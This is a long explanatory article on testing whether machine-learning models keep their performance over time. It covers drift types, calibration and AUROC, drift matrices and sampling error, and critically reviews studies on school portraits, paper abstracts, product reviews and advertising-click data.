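# Testing whether a machine-learning model's performance holds over time

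## What a test over time compares, and what can distort it

A machine-learning model is a rule for prediction that a computer fits to past cases. A bank might fit one to old loans, or a hospital to the records of former patients, and then apply it to people who come later. Developers normally test a model on cases they held back from the fitting and report a score, such as the share of them the model got right. Users also need to know whether last year's score will hold next year. Temporal robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance on data from periods later than its training data. It is hard to test because the cases change as the model gets older, and a single later score combines the effects of both.

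A cohort is a group of cases with a shared date, such as patients a hospital admitted in 2019 or people born in 1995. A frozen model is one whose parameters, thresholds and preprocessing stay unchanged while the tester runs it on later cohorts. Preprocessing is included because rescaling the inputs by the new cohort's averages gives the model a small update. A time-based split puts cases from before a cut date in the training data and later cases in the test data. A rolling-origin test repeats this split with several cut dates. A random split ignores dates, so training and test cases come from the same periods.

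A random split gives a fair estimate of performance on more cases from the same years, but it tends to overestimate future performance. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared random and time-based splits on six sources of medical data, including cancer registries, intensive-care records and chest X-rays. For the random split, they drew patients from the whole span of years. For the time-based split, they trained a model on the data up to each date in turn and tested it on every later period. The random-split score was usually higher than that of any model a hospital could have had at the time.

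Testing over time could also change the choice of model. On three cancer datasets, a neural network performed best or tied for best under random splits, but logistic regression overtook it once the models were about 30, 5 and 4 years old, respectively. Zhou and colleagues also reviewed the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found none that accounted for time in its tests.

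### What can change between two cohorts

Suppose a delivery firm uses a model to predict whether a parcel will arrive late. The model's only input, X, is whether the address is local or distant, and the outcome, Y, is whether the parcel arrives late. P(X) is then the mix of local and distant parcels, P(Y) is the share of all parcels that arrive late, and P(Y|X) is the share that arrive late within each group. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses the standard names for changes in these quantities: covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed, label shift is a change in P(Y), and concept drift is a change in P(Y|X).

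| | Distant share | Late, local | Late, distant | Late, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last year | 20% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| More distant orders: P(X) | 40% | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Hard winter, odds of lateness double: P(Y) | 20% | 9.5% | 40% | 15.6% |
| Depot on the long route closes: P(Y\|X) | 20% | 5% | 45% | 13% |

A model that learned last year's lateness rates, 5% for local parcels and 25% for distant ones, is still exactly right when customers order more from far away, but it is badly wrong about distant parcels after the depot closes. The overall lateness rate is 13% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. This overall rate, P(Y), is the average of P(Y|X) over the mix P(X), so a shift in either one changes it.

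P(Y|X) has also changed in the hard winter, but only by one common factor on every parcel's odds of being late. Bayes' rule gives exactly such a factor in the textbook version of label shift, where there are more late parcels but their make-up is the same as before. This matters for repair, because one adjustment then corrects all the predictions.

All of these are temporal changes, meaning real changes in the world. A change in how the data are gathered can look like any of them. If the firm starts to log only parcels with a tracking number, the mix in its records shifts while its business stays the same. If it starts counting a parcel as late after noon instead of after six, P(Y|X) shifts in the data even though deliveries are no slower. Differences that come from how people selected, labelled or counted the cases are sampling artefacts, and so are differences due to chance.

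*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) followed one screening score through five US school surveys from 2015 to 2023. The 2021 survey took place in the autumn instead of the spring. The 2023 survey replaced paper with tablets, and its response rate was 35.4%, compared with 60% in 2015. A change in the score's performance over those years could come from changes in the students or from any of these differences between the surveys.

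### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is only one way to score a model. Many models give a probability, which lets a tester check two properties, and a model can easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

Discrimination is how well the model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about a quarter of the parcels that the model gives a 25% risk of being late should be late. The crudest check compares the average prediction with the overall frequency of the outcome. A finer check is the calibration slope,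 which is 1 when the predictions are spread out as much as they should be and below 1 when they are too extreme.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian cancer that had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then appear to need extensive surgery.

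The passage of time has a similar but less drastic effect. In the hard winter, the parcel model still ranks distant parcels as more likely to be late than local ones, and its AUROC barely moves, from 0.695 to 0.685. Yet it predicts that 9% of parcels will be late, and 15.6% are. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, found this pattern in a model that predicts severe tooth loss from a US health survey. They froze the model in 2016 and ran it on surveys up to 2024. AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850. The share of people with severe tooth loss fell from 20.2% to 16.3%, but the model still predicted a rate of roughly one in five, so by 2024 there were only 79 actual cases for every 100 predicted.

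Similarly, the suicide screening score's AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, while the score overestimated average risk in three of the four later surveys. Ma and colleagues also tested ways to correct it. In all 50 paired repetitions with only 250 newly labelled records, shifting every prediction by the same amount worked better than refitting the whole model. Refitting lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043.

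*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry, calls the two situations level drift and structural drift. Level drift is a change in baseline risk that leaves the predictors' relative weights intact. When the weights themselves change, the drift is structural and no uniform adjustment helps. In the registry study, the whole model's discrimination held and its calibration slope stayed near 1 because changes in the predictors' associations with death partly cancelled out. This happened even though 15 of the 37 adjusted associations differed between two eras, which would suggest structural drift.

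AUROC can also fall while calibration stays good. Suppose the delivery firm stops making local deliveries. The model now predicts a 25% chance of lateness for every parcel, and a quarter of them are late, so calibration is perfect. AUROC is 0.5 because all parcels get the same score, but the model has not deteriorated. A lower AUROC in a later cohort may mean only that its cases are more alike.

### The drift matrix

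A drift matrix is a table of scores with one row for each training period and one column for each test period. M(i,j) is the score of the model trained on period i and tested on cases from period j. The example below is invented and gives accuracies in per cent. Its diagonal scores, where the training and test periods are the same, come from cases that the model did not see in training.

| Training period | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
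| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
| 2022 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| 2023 | 85 | 84 | 82 |

In the top row, the model stays the same and the test period changes. Accuracy falls from 90 to 78, a 12-point loss for someone who deployed that model in 2021 and left it alone. The row alone doesn't show whether the model went out of date or the 2023 cases are harder for any model. A flat row is just as ambiguous, because an easier test can hide a model's ageing.

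Down the last column the test period is fixed and the age of the training data changes. All three models face the same 2023 cases, so the difficulty of the test cannot explain the differences between them. The 2021 model scores 78 and the 2023 model 82, which puts the gain from up-to-date training data at 4 points. Together the two readings split the loss:

M(1,1) − M(1,3) = [M(1,1) − M(3,3)] + [M(3,3) − M(1,3)]

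12 = 8 + 4

A model trained on 2023 data scores 8 points less on 2023 data than the 2021 model scored on 2021 data. The 2021 model scores 12 points less on 2023 data than on 2021 data, so only 4 of those points are a shortfall against a model that a developer could have trained on the new data. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) proposes the matching ratio, M(1,3)/M(3,3), which is the old model's score on the new data divided by the new model's. Here it is 78/82, or 0.95.

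That split is arithmetic, but calling its parts "harder test" and "outdated model" is an interpretation. The 2023 model is a convenient reference, but it may not be the best possible model for the 2023 data. If its training data were few or badly labelled, M(3,3) is too low and the old model looks less outdated than it is. The 8 points could also come from noisier labels in the 2023 test set, which would be an artefact, or from a real change that makes the outcome less predictable.

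In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) point out that most earlier studies used one fixed test period, which can show how much newer training data helps but not whether a model deteriorates over time. They tested for both effects on four language tasks, such as finding names in tweets and judging the sentiment of product reviews. Performance did not fall over time on every task, but newer training data helped on all of them. A model's performance can therefore stay steady even when a model trained on newer data would do better.

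A single test period can be unusual. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names than earlier ones, and a test on that year alone may exaggerate the value of recent training data. *Mind the Gap* (2021), a study of language models, guarded against this by repeating its comparison for five test periods, each time with equal amounts of training data. In a second experiment, it kept the test set at 2018–2019 and moved the training period back in six-month steps, again with equal amounts of training data, and the models' predictions of the text got steadily worse. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) summarizes the scores of models from different training periods on one test period by the slope of a line through them.

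Equal size matters because a larger training set can give a model an advantage unrelated to the age of its data. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on everything up to its cut date, as a firm that regularly retrains would do. Their later models therefore have both newer data and more data, and a column of results mixes the two advantages. Agarwal and Nenkova avoid this by training on one period at a time. Even then, the contents of a training set may be older than its date. *What Improves During Pretraining* (2026) tests eight language models on the same questions, one for each year from 2017 to 2024. The year is when a crawler collected the web pages, so a page in the 2024 set may be ten years old.

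Summary numbers can also mislead, just as single cells can. Holzinger and Colletti average the diagonal, average the "future" cells, in which the test period is later than the training period, and call the difference decay. For the invented matrix, these figures are 86, 81 and 5. If the training period made no difference and every model scored 90 on 2021, 86 on 2022 and 82 on 2023, the diagonal would still average 86, but the future cells would average 83.3 because they come only from the later, harder test years. The measure would then show 2.7 points of decay even though the models' age had no effect on their scores.

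### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a cohort is p and the tester draws n independent cases. The measured accuracy varies from draw to draw with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

and lands within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. With 1,000 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so measured values between 88% and 92% are unremarkable. For the difference between two separate cohorts the errors combine:

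√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If a model scores 91% on 1,000 cases from one year and 87% on 1,000 from the next, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. The 4-point fall is nearly three times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

This second formula suits a comparison along a row, where the cohorts contain different cases. Down a column, two models face the same cases, and only the cases on which they disagree help show which model is more accurate. If the 2023 model in the matrix is right and the 2021 model wrong on 70 of 1,000 cases, and the opposite holds on 30, the difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.0. The formula for separate cohorts would have given 1.8. Column comparisons are often more precise because they use the same cases for both models.

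Both formulas assume independent cases, but records often come in groups, such as several visits by the same patient. If 200 patients make five hospital visits each, and the model is either right about all five of a patient's visits or wrong about all five, the 1,000 visits provide only 200 independent observations. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.95. Real data lie between this extreme and full independence. With m records per person and a correlation ρ between the model's errors on the same person's records, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five visits and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises by about 73%.

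The usual remedies are to take one record per person or to resample whole groups when computing the standard error. Ma and colleagues resampled the survey's sampling clusters rather than individual students. In the tooth-loss study, Lam and colleagues compared how prediction error had changed in two surveys. The simple calculation gave a standard error of 0.0168 and a significant result. Resampling that accounted for the surveys' design raised it to 0.0251, and the confidence interval then included zero.

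Repeated records of the same person can also inflate the score itself if they are split between the training and test data, because the model may recognise someone whose records it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues kept all of each patient's X-rays on the same side of the split.

The choice of cut date, which none of this covers, is enough to change the result on advertising-click data. A difference within the noise also doesn't establish that a model has held up. To claim that, the tester needs enough cases and a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that still counts as unimportant and is fixed in advance.

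### Comparing like with like

The fall from 91% to 87% was too large for chance. It could still come entirely from the mix of cases. Suppose the parcel firm's model is right about 95% of local parcels and 75% of distant ones, in both years, and that the distant share rises from 20% to 40%:

First year: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91

Second year: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 75 = 87

The model is exactly as good as before on every kind of parcel. Standardisation makes this visible by reweighting the cohorts to the same mix before comparing them. If a(c,g) is the accuracy in cohort c on group g, and s(g) is the share of group g in the common mix, the standardised accuracy is

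A*(c) = Σ s(g) × a(c,g)

with the sum running over the groups. With the first year's mix as the standard, both years score 91.

*Who experiences large model decay and why* (2025) gives a general formula for the change in average loss as the sum of two terms. The first is the change caused by the new mix of inputs if the relation between input and outcome stays as it was. The second is the change caused by the new relation, averaged over the new mix. In the parcel example, the first term accounts for all 4 points and the second is zero.

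If some kinds of case occur in only one cohort, nobody can tell how the model would have done on them in the other. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) therefore compare the two cohorts on a shared mix that gives most weight to cases common in both. If p and q are the frequencies of a kind of case in the two cohorts, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). For the parcels, the shared mix is 72% local and 28% distant, and the model scores 89.4% on it in either year. The drop from 91% to 87% can then be split into three steps. Moving from the old mix to the shared one lowers the score by 1.6 points, switching from the old relation to the new one on the shared mix changes nothing, and moving from the shared mix to the new one lowers the score by 2.4 points. With many inputs, cases don't fall into clear groups that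 can be counted, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to tell the two cohorts apart and derive the weights from its predictions.

The steps call for different repairs. If harder but familiar cases have become more common, the developer can reweight the old training data. If the relation has changed, only new labels or new inputs will help. A small total change can also be the sum of large changes that offset each other. Ma and colleagues split the change in reported suicide attempts in a similar way, and in three of the later surveys, the change in students' characteristics and the change in risk at given characteristics had opposite effects.

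Standardisation requires judgement. It adjusts only for differences that the tester recorded. If distant parcels also became heavier and nobody weighed them, the adjusted scores will still differ, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Standardisation also can't show whether the mix changed in the world or only in the records. And the adjusted score is the wrong one for some purposes. If distant orders really have doubled, the model's score on the firm's actual orders will be 87%, whatever the standardised score is.

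These are the artefacts to watch for in tests over time:

- later cases that are harder for every model, old or new
- a cut date that happens to fall just before an unusual stretch
- training data with cases or labels from after the cut date
- a change in record-keeping, or in who enters the records, that looks like a change in the people
- new test cases matched to old ones on a noisy measure of difficulty
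- cohorts too small to reveal a loss that would matter
- old test questions, with their answers, in a language model's training text
- a change in the test or its scoring that looks like a change in the model

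## School portraits, product reviews and paper abstracts: is the model ageing or is the test getting harder?

School yearbook photographs are a popular test of whether a model's performance lasts, because they span a century and the task never changes. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) collected 37,921 front-facing portraits of American high-school students for historical research and for estimating when a photograph was taken. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used the collection to test performance over time, training a network to predict a student's gender from portraits taken between 1930 and 1970. The network correctly classified 98.0% of held-out portraits from those years and 79.5% of portraits from 1971 to 2013.

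The portraits were one of five datasets in the benchmark, which had six tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for every task except predicting deaths in hospital, for which it gives AUROC times 100.

| Task | Same period | Later period | Later period, model trained on all periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender from school portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use from satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
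| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| News category from headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of paper from title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

We can't tell from these losses how common such losses are, because Yao and colleagues admitted a dataset only if its scores dropped substantially over time. They also tried a range of cut dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest gap in scores between the two periods. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to compare 13 training methods, most of them meant to make models more robust. None was consistently better than ordinary training.

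Yao and colleagues also considered whether the later cases were simply harder. They trained models on data from all periods and tested them on the later cases (the last column). Scores rose on five of the six tasks and fell on readmission. They concluded that difficulty was not the cause of the losses, but did not address the readmission result. Some training cases may also have leaked into the test set, because it contains every case from the later period and they don't mention removing the ones they used to train the all-period models. If those cases stayed in, the scores in the last column are too high.

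### Which networks lose most

Holzinger and Colletti returned to the portraits with a much larger design. They used 104 of the years from 1905 to 2013 as cut dates, trained each network on all the portraits up to each date, and tested it on portraits from every year. They did this with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and averaged the results.

Holzinger and Colletti trained 12 of their 21 networks on the portraits alone. These were of four kinds. Multilayer perceptrons treat a picture as a list of pixels. Convolutional networks slide small filters across it to detect a local pattern wherever it occurs, and residual networks are convolutional networks with added shortcuts between layers. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. The other nine networks were pretrained encoders, which other developers had already trained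 on large image collections. Holzinger and Colletti left these encoders unchanged and fitted only a final layer to the portraits.

The table's first three columns of numbers average the published scores of each family's networks over the whole drift matrix. The last three give the average drop in performance for a single cut date, and a minus sign means the networks did better on later years.

| Family | Same period | Later years | Loss | Loss, cut at 1944 | Loss, cut at 1978 | Loss, cut at 2012 |
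| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional | 90.7 | 77.4 | 13.3 | 16.7 | −5.3 | −6.4 |
| Residual | 88.7 | 75.6 | 13.1 | 16.2 | −1.4 | −7.1 |
| Perceptron | 80.0 | 69.3 | 10.7 | 12.4 | −4.8 | −5.3 |
| Vision transformer | 72.9 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 20.3 | −5.9 | −8.4 |
| Pretrained encoder | 71.8 | 62.6 | 9.1 | 21.4 | −4.4 | −6.1 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that are most accurate within the training period lose the most accuracy afterwards. They argue that this is because convolutional networks rely on sharp local cues, which lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They mapped which pixels most affected the output. For the convolutional network, these were mainly around the eyes, while for the perceptron they were spread over the whole picture, including the background.

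The whole-matrix averages fit this conclusion, but they also show that convolutional networks, which lose the most (13.3 points), still do best on later portraits, nearly 15 points ahead of the pretrained encoders.

A weak network also has less accuracy to lose, because guessing gets about half the portraits right. Convolutional networks start 40.7 points above chance and lose 33% of that margin, while the pretrained encoders start 21.8 points above and lose 42%. Ranking all five families by the share lost reverses their order.

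The results for individual cut dates don't support the conclusion well either. With a cut at 1944, the pretrained encoders lose the most performance. With a cut at 1978 or 2012, every model family does better on later years than on the year of the cut.

### Newer data and more data

Because the training sets are cumulative, the later networks learn from far more data as well as newer data. Based on the counts from Yao and colleagues, the training set contains about 4,000 portraits when it ends in 1944 and more than 26,000 when it ends in 2012.

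Cumulative training also affects the comparison between families because of how Holzinger and Colletti average the matrix. The 1905 network is tested on 103 later years, and the 2012 network on one. The earliest quarter of the cut dates therefore supplies 44% of the cells for later years, but only a quarter of the same-period cells. Most of those cut dates fall before 1930, and the collection has only about 730 portraits from before then.

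Suppose that a network's age has no effect and that accuracy depends only on the amount of training data. One family improves steadily from 50% at the first cut date to 98% at the last, and another from 50% to 80%. The first family averages 74% on the same period and 66% on later years, because the early networks, which had less training data, count for more in the second average. The other family averages 65% and 60%. The measure would show a loss of 8 points for the stronger family and 5 for the weaker one, although no network has aged. At least part of the reported pattern could arise this way.

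The results by gap in years have a similar problem. Holzinger and Colletti plot accuracy against the number of years between the cut date and the test year, averaged over all cut dates. The convolutional and residual networks start near 90% at a gap of zero and fall most steeply. The curves converge and cross, and at the longest gaps every network is close to 50%.

The apparent forgetting at the right-hand end of the plot is weak evidence of ageing, because only the first four cut dates have a test year 100 places ahead of them, and the networks from those dates had seen very few portraits. The 1905 networks average between 44.7% and 50.7% on later years, so they had hardly learned the task.

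Training sets of equal size would avoid these problems. If a tester also keeps the networks trained on cumulative data, the difference between the two sets of scores shows how much the extra data contributed.

The test sets also differ in size. For years after the cut date, Holzinger and Colletti test on all the portraits, since the network has seen none of them. For the cut year and earlier, they test on the 30% that they held back. This doesn't bias the comparison, but it makes the same-period scores noisier. All the published scores for 2012 are, after rounding, multiples of 1/190, which with five seeds implies a test set of 38 portraits. An accuracy of 93% on 38 portraits has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain the largest convolutional network's rise from 93.2% on 2012 to 98.2% on 2013. The fact that 19 of the 21 networks improved is only weak evidence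 against chance, because they were all tested on the same 38 portraits. For 1905, every score is 40, 50, 60 or 70%, which suggests a test set of two portraits.

The portraits are split individually into training and test sets, so students from the same school, photographed by the same studio in front of the same backdrop, can end up in both. If this helps a network, it helps only with the years it was trained on, which makes the later drop in performance look larger than it is.

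### Years that are hard for every model

The portraits also give some direct evidence that difficulty changed. When trained on portraits up to 1944, the largest convolutional network classified 97.1% of the 1944 portraits correctly. When trained on the far larger set of portraits up to 1978, it classified only 85.9% of the 1978 portraits correctly, but averaged 91.4% on later years. Ageing alone should have lowered its accuracy after 1978, so the portraits from around 1978 were probably harder than those before and after.

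Yao and colleagues noticed something similar. Their networks, trained on portraits up to 1970, were more accurate on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s. Hairstyles are an obvious possible explanation, but neither team tested it.

The clearest case comes from another dataset that Holzinger and Colletti used, titles and abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The networks sorted papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories and were scored by AUROC, averaged over the categories. Most network families scored around 97% or 98% on papers from the training period and about 3 points lower on later papers.

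One recurrent network, a kind that reads text word by word, scored 98.8% on papers from 2016 after training on papers up to that year, then averaged 96.6% on papers from 2017 to 2025. The same network trained on papers up to 2024 scored only 96.5% on that year's papers, despite having eight more years of training data. This suggests that most of the drop came from papers becoming harder to classify, though the comparison is rough because it sets a nine-year average against a single year. One guess is that more papers now span artificial intelligence, machine learning and computer vision, three of the seven categories.

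The third dataset is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, with a cut date every six months. The networks predict each review's star rating from its text. Holzinger and Colletti used three random seeds, as they did with the abstracts. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error averaged first within each star rating and then across the ratings, so that the many five-star reviews don't dominate it.

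The claim about accurate networks has better support here. Recurrent networks had the lowest average error within the training period, 0.697, and their error rose by 0.117 on later reviews. The error of a simple network that ignores word order rose less, by 0.080 from 0.761. Recurrent networks also had the largest increase at three of the four cut dates for which Holzinger and Colletti list averages by network family.

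Even so, the recurrent networks were more accurate than the simple ones on later reviews, with an average error of 0.813 against 0.841. Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking reverses far enough into the future, but in their family averages the recurrent networks fall behind the simple ones only for the first cut date, in 2014, when the networks had six months of reviews to learn from. For the listed cut dates from 2017 on, the recurrent networks and the transformers have the lowest errors on later reviews of any family.

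The recurrent networks' loss also shrinks as the cut date gets later, from 0.242 for the first half of 2014 to 0.059 for the first half of 2023. Holzinger and Colletti point out that the later networks have fewer years ahead of them, but these networks also have up to 19 times as many half-years of training data. The same-period error fell too, from about 0.86 in early 2014 to 0.63 in early 2020. Having fewer years ahead can't explain that drop, so it must come from more data, easier reviews or both.

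### Pretrained parts and what they have already seen

A cut date is less meaningful when the encoder is pretrained. The web images used to pretrain it probably include hairstyles of the 1980s, even if its final layer was trained only on portraits up to 1944. This didn't help much on the portraits, since the encoders lost the most performance with that cut date.

Pretraining on later data may matter more for text. Every text network that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as its base. Even a network with a cut date of 2008 therefore drew on word meanings from text written years later. They say the losses on abstracts were small because RoBERTa had already learned the vocabulary. Those losses can't show how well a model built in 2008 would have lasted.

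Agarwal and Nenkova had the same overlap in their study, but concluded from two sets of experiments that it probably didn't explain their results. They also trained networks on the same data starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, and these deteriorated dramatically. Pretraining therefore seems to make models more robust, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from better representations in general and how much from exposure to material from after the cut date. A clean test would need an encoder trained only on material from before that date.

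### Measuring a model against one trained on the later period

Iovine and colleagues designed their ratio of the old model's score to the new model's because the usual gap between same-period and later scores mixes slow adaptation with harder data. If A(t,τ) is the accuracy of a model trained in year t and tested on year τ, the ratio is

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

They set it to 1 if the old model happens to beat the new one, and they add three measures:

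- The temporal adaptation score is the old model's average accuracy over the next n years, divided by the average accuracy of the models trained in each of those years.
- The stability horizon is the largest number of years h for which g(t,t+h) is still at least some chosen level δ.
- The drift horizon is the first h at which a running total S passes a chosen threshold λ. The total starts at zero, and each year it changes by |A(t,t+h) − A(t,t)| − ε, without ever falling below zero. The tolerance ε is there to filter out small fluctuations.

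Here is an invented example, with accuracies in per cent:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained in year 0 | 96 | 88 | 80 | 75 |
| Model trained in the test year | 96 | 92 | 84 | 79 |
| Ratio g | 1 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.949 |

The old model averages 81% over the three later years, 15 points below its first score of 96%. The models trained in those years average 85%, which is also 11 points below that score, so retraining every year would have recovered only 4 of the 15 points. The temporal adaptation score is 81/85, or 0.95. If the up-to-date models had scored 96% every year, the usual measure, the drop from the first score, would still be 15 points, but the adaptation score would be 0.84 and retraining would be well worthwhile.

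The stability horizon depends heavily on δ. At 0.95 it is two years, and at 0.9 it is three, which is as far as the data go. For the drift horizon, with a tolerance of 2 points and a threshold of 15, the running total is 6 after the first year and 20 after the second, so drift sets in at year 2. But the old model's score stays at about 95% of the up-to-date model's throughout. The drift horizon compares the model with its own first score, so it mixes the model's ageing with changes in the test's difficulty, which the ratio was meant to separate. It also counts an improvement as drift, since it uses the absolute difference.

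The adaptation score changes the interpretation of the portrait results. For one of the methods Iovine and colleagues tested, accuracy around 1970 was about 99% on portraits from the same period and 77% on later ones. The adaptation score at that point was close to 0.9, and dividing 77 by 0.9 puts the up-to-date models at roughly 86%. About 13 of the 22 points lost were therefore due to harder portraits and about 9 to an outdated model. Iovine and colleagues reasonably attribute most of the drop to difficulty, but the 9 points lost to an outdated model are still substantial.

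The benchmark's best-known number, an 18.5-point loss on portraits, comes from a single cut at 1970. When Iovine and colleagues reran ordinary training with the benchmark's own code and averaged over many cut dates, accuracy was 94.7% on portraits from the training period and 91.8% on later ones, a loss of 2.9 points. Some of the difference between the two losses may arise because they tested fewer years ahead, but 1970 was clearly an unfavourable cut date.

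The results on satellite images are harder to interpret. Iovine and colleagues report drift horizons of 6.0 to 6.7 years for all six methods and take this as a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. But they could look only six years ahead, and they entered a 7 whenever the total never passed the threshold. For the one method whose yearly values they list, eight of the ten are 7s, so an average of 6.4 years mostly reflects the length of the window.

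Another problem is that Iovine and colleagues treat the reference model's performance as the best achievable for its year. With ordinary training, their satellite models got 31.9% right on the year they were trained on. Yao and colleagues trained one model on many earlier years, and it got 54.1% right on later images. A single year of images was evidently too little to learn from, so a model could match this reference and still do far worse than older but more plentiful data would allow.

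## Advertising clicks: how the choice of cut date changes the answer

The portrait benchmark's best-known loss depended on a cut date in 1970. In advertising data, moving the cut date by a single day can change the result. Automated auctions sell advertising space in apps and on web pages, and bidders use models to predict the probability that a viewer will click. They multiply that probability by the value of a click to decide what to bid, so wrong probabilities lead to wrong bids even if the model ranks viewers well.

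Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, tested three click-prediction models on a public log of mobile adverts from Avazu, an advertising company. The log covers 40.4 million impressions (single showings of an advert) from 21 to 30 October 2014, and viewers clicked on 17% of them. One model is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of the impression. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-v2, are neural networks that also learn how features combine.

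For the random split, Liu drew training and test impressions from all ten days. For the time-based splits, Liu trained each model on five days and tested it on each of the next four. The first training period ran from Tuesday 21 to Saturday 25 October, and the second started and ended a day later. The table compares the random split with the nearest test day, which was Sunday 26 October for the first cut date and Monday 27 October for the second.

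| Model | AUROC, random | AUROC, first cut | AUROC, second cut | Calibration error, random | Calibration error, first cut | Calibration error, second cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 | 0.0051 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 | 0.0038 | 0.0069 | 0.0040 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | 0.0044 |

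At the first cut date, the random split's AUROC is higher by 0.0135 to 0.0141. At the second, the differences are −0.0002, +0.0008 and −0.0009. Someone who tried only the first date would conclude that random splits overestimate performance on the next day. If they had tried only the second, they would conclude that the choice of split makes no difference.

The amount of training data may explain part of the contrast. The random-split models had 20% more training impressions than the models from the first cut date, but only 1% more than those from the second. The test days also differ. At the second cut date, the random split's advantage returns on the third and fourth test days, when it is between 0.0087 and 0.0189.

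### Easy days and hard days

Liu's scores for the logistic regression form a small drift matrix. The 26 October score and the second model's 27 October score exclude the first six hours of those days, which Liu reserved for another experiment.

| Trained on | 26 Oct | 27 Oct | 28 Oct | 29 Oct | 30 Oct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21–25 Oct | 0.7320 | 0.7384 | 0.7497 | 0.7352 | – |
| 22–26 Oct | – | 0.7457 | 0.7517 | 0.7368 | 0.7277 |

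The older model does better on its third day, 28 October, than on its first, and better than the result from the random split. Ageing can't explain that, so 28 October must have been an easier day for it.

Both models were tested on all of 28 and 29 October. The model whose training data is a day newer scores higher by 0.0020 on the 28th and 0.0016 on the 29th, though some of this gain may come from its larger training set. Both models score about 0.015 lower on the 29th than on the 28th, a drop at least seven times as large as the gain. For the neural networks, the gain is between 0.0009 and 0.0051, and the drop is between 0.013 and 0.015.

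Liu's second cut date helps to separate the effect of days that are hard to predict from the effect of the model's ageing, but the two training periods share four of their five days. Neither period includes the weekdays of its first two test days. A model trained on data from Tuesday to Saturday had no Sunday data, so its low score on Sunday 26 October could be due to the day of the week. A longer log would allow training on whole weeks.

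### Calibration doesn't simply get worse with age

The calibration error in the table is a finer measure than a comparison of averages. To calculate it, Liu sorts the predictions into 15 equally wide probability bands, takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual click rate in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more impressions.

Logistic regression's calibration error on the random split is just over half its error on the nearest day at both cut dates. For the networks, this ratio depends on the cut date and on the random seed used in training. At the first cut date, DCN-v2's ratio is 74%, 104% or 58%, depending on the seed. Because of this variation, Liu draws no conclusion from the networks' ratios. The random split gives a lower calibration error than the test day in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model, cut date and test day, depending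 on the seed.

Liu predicted that calibration error would grow with distance from the training period, but it didn't for any model. The logistic regression's average calibration errors on the four test days were 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 with the first cut date, and 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107 with the second. The nearest day therefore can't be assumed to have the lowest error. The newer logistic regression was worse calibrated than the older one on 28 and 29 October, although it ranked impressions slightly better.

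### Why millions of cases can be a small sample

A day with 4 million impressions gives a very precise score. If the impressions were independent, the standard error of that day's AUROC would be about 0.0004. But a claim about drift covers days in general, including untested ones, and the log has few days to generalise from.

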